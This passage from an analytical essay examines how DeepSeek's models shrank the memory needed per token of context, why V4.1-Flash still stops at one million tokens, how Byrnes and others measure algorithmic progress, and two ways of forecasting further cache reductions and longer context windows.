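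The two-year gap may also be peculiar to DeepSeek. MiniMax-Text-01, with a cache of about 41 KB per token in January 2025, fills the gap a little, and Google may have filled much more of it. If Pope's estimate of 1,667 bytes for Gemini 3.1 is right, and if that model reads everything it stores, Google had a smaller cache than V4's before V4 existed. V4 would then have been a jump for open models but would only have brought them closer to Google. The leading American developers keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how steadily the industry's best figure fell.

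### Why V4.1-Flash still offers one million tokens

A full context window on DeepSeek's models now takes less memory than it did in 2023. V1 needed 1.6 GB for 4,000 tokens, while V4.1-Flash needs 0.89 GB for a million. At that rate, ten million tokens would take 8.9 GB, the same as V2's 128,000-token window at 16 bits, so DeepSeek evidently could store a window ten times as long. A window of 100 million tokens would take 89 GB, less than a third of a Rubin GPU's memory.

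Something other than memory is therefore limiting the window. One candidate is prefill. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million new input tokens off-peak, $0.003 for input it has already processed and $0.60 for output, and doubles all three at peak times, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. At the off-peak prices:

| Input | Price to process it once | Idealised hardware cost | Price to reuse it |
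|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $0.15 | under $0.01 | $0.003 |
| 10 million tokens | $1.50 | $0.11 | $0.03 |
| 100 million tokens | $15.00 | about $9 | $0.30 |

An agent that made a hundred requests about the same ten million tokens would pay about $4.50 for input. DeepSeek could probably offer that at its current prices, because it would lose money only if real costs were more than ten times the idealised ones. At 100 million tokens, the margin is too thin to cover real costs, which are probably several times the idealised ones, so DeepSeek would have to charge more per token or find a cheaper way to read the input.

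The result is similar for the scans that remain in V4.1-Flash. The idealised cost of output is a tenth of DeepSeek's price with ten million tokens of context, but equals the full price with 100 million. So prefill and scanning are serious obstacles to a window of 100 million tokens but not to one of ten million.

Training is a more likely obstacle at ten million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in batches of 100.6 million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A batch of that size holds about a hundred sequences of one million tokens, ten of ten million, or one of 100 million. DeepSeek also masks attention between documents that share a sequence, so to train at ten million tokens it would need single documents or agent records that long, which are scarce.

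Accuracy may be just as big an obstacle. V4's retrieval scores already decline beyond 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek published no retrieval score for V4.1-Flash at one million. Its plans include more retrieval tests, lower costs, more data, larger models and more reinforcement learning, but not a longer window. It would make sense for DeepSeek to improve accuracy within the current window before extending it.

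Demand is the hardest candidate to assess, because there seem to be no public figures on how many requests come close to one million tokens. DeepSeek's own tests provide mixed evidence. Its model kept improving on very long command-line tasks as the maximum context grew to a million tokens. But DeepSeek ran visual tasks with a window of 512,000 tokens, and for one security test it chose software that summarises old context.

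DeepSeek also tested teams of agents, in which a lead agent can give a teammate a task without passing on its own history. On ProgramBench, a programming test, teams succeeded in 30.0 percent of attempts after eight hours, and a single agent succeeded in 20.4 percent. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of larger software projects, teams scored 32.9 percent after 20 hours, and a single agent scored 28.2 percent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It also compared the strongest team setups it observed with the best available single agents. Still, if several agents with ordinary windows do better than one, developers have less reason to pay for a very long window.

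On this evidence, training and accuracy are the most likely limits at ten million tokens, and uncertain demand makes the expense of overcoming them harder to justify. It is also early to judge, since V4.1-Flash is less than three months old and DeepSeek describes it as the smallest model in a new family. A larger successor with a longer window would not need a smaller cache than V4.1-Flash has.

### Byrnes's separate category

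Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. A smaller cache barely affects that measure, because it mainly helps when people use the finished model on long inputs.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats long-context inventions separately from other algorithmic improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and its tuning, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30 percent a year, far below the popular estimates of 3x or 4x a year. He considers the inventions that "unlock" long windows very important, but doesn't know how to quantify them. Examples are multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention, and YaRN, a method for stretching position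 encodings.

The category matters for Byrnes's disagreement with Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. He is sceptical that long-context methods could account for more than a hundredfold of that, but doesn't rule it out.

DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction is in memory per token of context, which is not the figure Byrnes was looking for and can't be multiplied with gains in training efficiency. Its benefit also depends on the length of the input. At a few hundred tokens, the cache is tiny compared with the model's weights, so shrinking it barely reduces total memory use.

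Byrnes also describes a group of "optimizations", such as FlashAttention and storing fewer bits, whose gains can't keep growing exponentially because each has a ceiling. The border between the two groups is blurry, since FlashAttention did as much as any invention to make training on long sequences possible, and storing fewer bits contributed a factor of 3.6 to DeepSeek's reduction. But Byrnes's point about ceilings applies to the whole record. Seventeen bits, about two bytes, are enough to identify a token in V4's vocabulary of 128,000, and V4.1-Flash's cache uses only about 420 times as much per token. If the cache kept shrinking 5.6-fold a year, it would be no larger than the text by early 2030, and shrinking it further would mean compressing the text or discarding some of it.

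Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, and revised the post after readers objected to an earlier version. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including latent attention and YaRN, that an important study of algorithmic progress had not tested. The reader estimated that the field had produced more than 40 innovations, which suggests a steady supply of smaller gains. But the list doesn't show how much each one contributes, and Byrnes answered that better data could explain some of the improvement the reader attributed to algorithms.

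A researcher on that study also replied, saying that the team considers long-context inventions important but left them out because the study covers progress only up to 2023. Their omission is therefore not evidence that they were minor.

Another reader pointed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. In a statistical test of the contest's records, the clearest break came at the twelfth record, when contestants replaced dense attention with a faster method called FlexAttention. Progress per record was faster before the break, which was followed by a long run of smaller, regular gains. The result is weak evidence about progress per year, because the reader's summary of the test came from an AI model and the records came at uneven intervals.

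### A few large inventions or many small ones

Byrnes and the commenters discuss *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. Anson Ho, who reviews it in the Epoch AI newsletter, reports that two changes produced most of the gains it measured. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, from which developers learned to use smaller models and more data for the same amount of computation. The other inventions the team tested contributed very little.

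Both of the large changes improve efficiency more at larger scale. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of recent years gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Measured efficiency would therefore rise smoothly and rapidly from year to year even if researchers had stopped inventing new methods and only built larger models.

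Ho finds this plausible but not conclusive, because the estimate extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. Other estimates of yearly progress range from 1.1x to 300x. Ho's best guess is about 10x, including gains from better data, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model. Three inventions that help at any scale, including FlashAttention and rotary position encoding, together made training 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer made it 10 to 50 times as efficient, but only at large scale. Josephson guesses that inventions that help only at large scale account for about 99 percent of all past gains.

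Multi-query attention greatly shrinks the cache, but Josephson estimated its training gain at 1x, meaning no gain. This supports Byrnes's decision to count such inventions separately. It also limits what these studies can show about context windows, because a method with no gain by their measure can still determine how many users a chip can serve at once.

Still, the effect of scale is much the same in long contexts. DeepSeek's sparse attention reads 2,048 entries per layer at any context length. That cuts the entries read by half at 4,096 tokens, 62-fold at 128,000 and 488-fold at one million. As inputs get longer each year, the same invention saves more, which can make a single jump look like a steady decline in cost.

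Reductions in cache size also seem to be spread across more changes than gains in training efficiency. Two changes account for most of the total efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, whereas DeepSeek's 437-fold cut in cache size combines several reductions of about twofold to tenfold. Amodei has described a similar mixture at AI companies, with frequent gains of about 1.2x, occasional ones of about 2x and rare ones of about 10x. Such a mixture produces uneven progress that doesn't depend on one breakthrough.

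### Two ways to forecast

If the cost of context falls steadily, a forecaster can use a trend line:

cost after t years = cost today / gᵗ

With DeepSeek's rate at 16 bits, g is 5.6, and the memory for each token of context falls tenfold in about 16 months. If the cost falls in rare jumps, the forecast should instead be a probability. With an average of λ jumps a year, arriving independently of each other,

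chance of no jump in t years = e^(−λt)

DeepSeek made three cuts of at least twofold in 2.8 years, averaging about fivefold, so λ is about 1.1 jumps a year. Over the next year, this model gives a 33 percent chance of no jump, 37 percent of one and 30 percent of two or more. The trend line's forecast of a 5.6-fold cut is close to what one average jump would produce, but exactly one jump is less likely than not.

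Three events are too few to estimate λ precisely. The 90 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.8 jumps a year, so the chance of at least one jump in the next year could be anywhere from 26 to 94 percent. DeepSeek has also worked harder on its cache than most developers, so the estimate may be too high for a typical company.

A trend line predicts better over longer periods, because good and bad years partly cancel out. But even five years would typically bring from three to eight jumps. Eight fivefold cuts would shrink the cache almost 400,000-fold, far below the size of the text, so neither model can hold for that long unless the decline slows.

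Forecasting the window requires one more number, the share of jumps that a developer uses to lengthen it. Calling that share q,

chance of a longer window within t years = 1 − e^(−λqt)

DeepSeek lengthened its window with V2 and V4 but not with V4.1-Flash, so its q is two thirds. That gives a 52 percent chance of a longer window within a year and 77 percent within two. However, DeepSeek was catching up with lengths other companies already offered. The leading companies have mostly used their savings to cut prices and serve more users, so a q of one quarter seems more reasonable for them, although it is only a guess. It gives a 24 percent chance within a year and 42 percent within two.

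The leading companies' history can't narrow this down much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not exceeded the two-million-token context window that Google offered in May 2024. But even if they broke the record 0.9 times a year on average, there would still be a one in ten chance of a gap of two and a half years.
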